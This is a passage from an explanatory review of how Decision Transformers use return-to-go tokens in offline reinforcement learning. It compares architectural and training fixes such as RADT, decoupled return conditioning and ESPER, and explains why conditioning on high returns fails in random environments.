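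The return token clearly controls the choice here. Yet when it was set to 0.90, the states and actions in one first-layer attention head attended to the first observation, which shows the ball or key, and not to the return token. Anyone who looked only at that head would have concluded that the model ignores the return. When the token was set to 0, the actions in the same head did attend to a return token.

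Activation patching was less informative. The game gives its only reward at the end, so the return token has the same value at every step, and Bloom had to change all the copies together. Patching the output of one MLP recovered 87% of the difference between the two runs, but patching the next layer's MLP recovered none of it. Bloom found this strange and suspected a mistake.

### Making the model follow the request

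RADT takes the return tokens out of the main sequence and brings the return back in two ways in every layer. The first is a separate attention step in which states and actions can attend only to return tokens. The second changes each state or action vector $x$, after normalisation, to

$$(1 + \gamma)\,x + \beta,$$

multiplying entry by entry. Small networks compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the return-to-go at the same step, so this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the recorded agent's choices.

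RADT reduced the average error by 44.6% on the robots and by 65.5% on four Atari games. The study's introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, but its tables fit the figures above. Much of the Atari improvement comes from one game, Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error was very large and varied greatly between training runs.

On all four robots where Tanaka and colleagues tested the two parts separately, scaling and shifting alone gave smaller errors than the attention step alone. On the Ant data, for instance, the error was 19% of the Decision Transformer's with scaling and shifting, and 42% with the attention step. This suggests that a shortage of attention was not the main problem, because if it were, the attention step should have helped most.

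Yang and Zhang changed the training as well. They used a second network to estimate the expected return of an action in a given state. During training, they shifted the return tokens up or down and penalised the model if the estimated return of its action moved in the opposite direction.

| Model | Average error over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| RADT | 18.6 |
| New training, standard architecture | 12.8 |
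| New training and a small convolution layer | 9.0 |

The third row suggests that a standard Decision Transformer can follow its return tokens much better than it usually does. Most of the improvement came from training, so the original architecture is a less convincing explanation for the gap. RADT also did worse here than in its own study, and on one HalfCheetah dataset its error was 50, compared with 31 for the Decision Transformer. The two studies requested different ranges of returns and measured error differently, which may explain the disagreement.

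### One return token or the whole series

A Decision Transformer receives a return token for every step in its window. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest is needed. If the return tokens are 3, 2, 2, the last is the current request, and the differences between neighbours, 1 and 0, are the rewards already received. The earlier tokens therefore add only the past rewards. In the standard theory of decision-making, these rewards add nothing, because observations and actions already contain everything the past can reveal about the current state.

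The Decoupled Decision Transformer removes all return tokens from the input, leaving only observations and actions, which shortens the input by a third. It then uses the latest return-to-go to scale and shift the final hidden state before predicting the action. It was compared with an ordinary Decision Transformer and with a version that masks every return token except the latest.

| Model | Average score on nine robot datasets | Score on Hopper, mediocre agent |
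|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 75.0 | 68.3 |
| Older return tokens masked | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| Decoupled Decision Transformer | 82.6 | 99.4 |

Masking the older tokens made almost no difference, which is good evidence that they are redundant on these tasks, but also evidence against the claim that they do harm. The improvement in the last row must come mainly from something else, probably the way the return enters the model. Almost half of that improvement is on the single Hopper dataset. These scores measure how well a model performs, not whether it would follow a request for a low return.

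Even the rest of the history may matter little for these robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a small network that receives only the current state and the desired return, and matches the Decision Transformer on most of the robot datasets with far fewer parameters.

The older return tokens can still help when rewards contain information that the observations don't. Wang and colleagues also mention states that look almost identical but give very different rewards. In such cases they would add the past rewards to the observations instead of giving them separate tokens.

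### When a high return was luck

Following the return token can be a mistake in a random environment, where a high recorded return may reflect luck instead of good actions. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game in which the recorded agent chose each of three actions equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other averages −5.

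Of the episodes with a return of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third were lucky gambles. A model that has learned these proportions and is given a target return of 1 will gamble a third of the time. Its average return will be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the episodes labelled 1 never include the gambles that lost.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which requesting the highest return leads the model to choose the worse of two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the other gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever returns 1, so a model given a return token of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. If the recorded agent chose both actions equally often, a model that ignored the return token and copied the agent would average 0.5.

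Conditioning on a return of 0.9 would solve this problem, but a suitable target return isn't always available. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and the agent in the training data took the good action only a tenth of the time. Both actions then account for equally many returns of 1. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9.

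One reply is that many tasks involve little chance. For rewards between 0 and 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest probability that a step has an unexpected outcome, $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that a recorded episode has the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. With ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With $\epsilon = 0$ it disappears. The simulated robots and Atari games that researchers usually use as tests are close to this case.

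However, the bound assumes unlimited data, and high returns can be very rare in the recorded data even when nothing is random. A return token describes a whole episode, so the model, unlike methods that learn values from individual steps, can't generally combine the good start of one episode with the good end of another. In experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, those methods did much better in mazes that required combining episodes, while the Decision Transformer did best on a small set of good human demonstrations.

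Paster and colleagues' own solution, ESPER, changes what the token contains. It groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's random responses. Wins and losses from the same gamble then belong to the same group. The token contains the group's average return, which is an estimate of the expected return. In the game above, this is 1 for the safe action and −2.5 and −5 for the gambles, so a model given a target of 1 always takes the safe action. The grouping can fail if ESPER can't learn to predict the environment well.

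On 2048, a sliding puzzle with random new tiles, ESPER reached the target tile in 81% of games and the Decision Transformer in 57%. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not help. But Wang and colleagues later trained an ordinary Decision Transformer on the same data and reached 93%, so the game's randomness can't fully explain the earlier 57%.

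This may be because their version always takes the most probable action. In the three-action game, that rule would select the safe action every time, because its probability is two-thirds. The rule would not help in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' first example, where a model given a target return of 1 assigns the gamble a probability of 100%.
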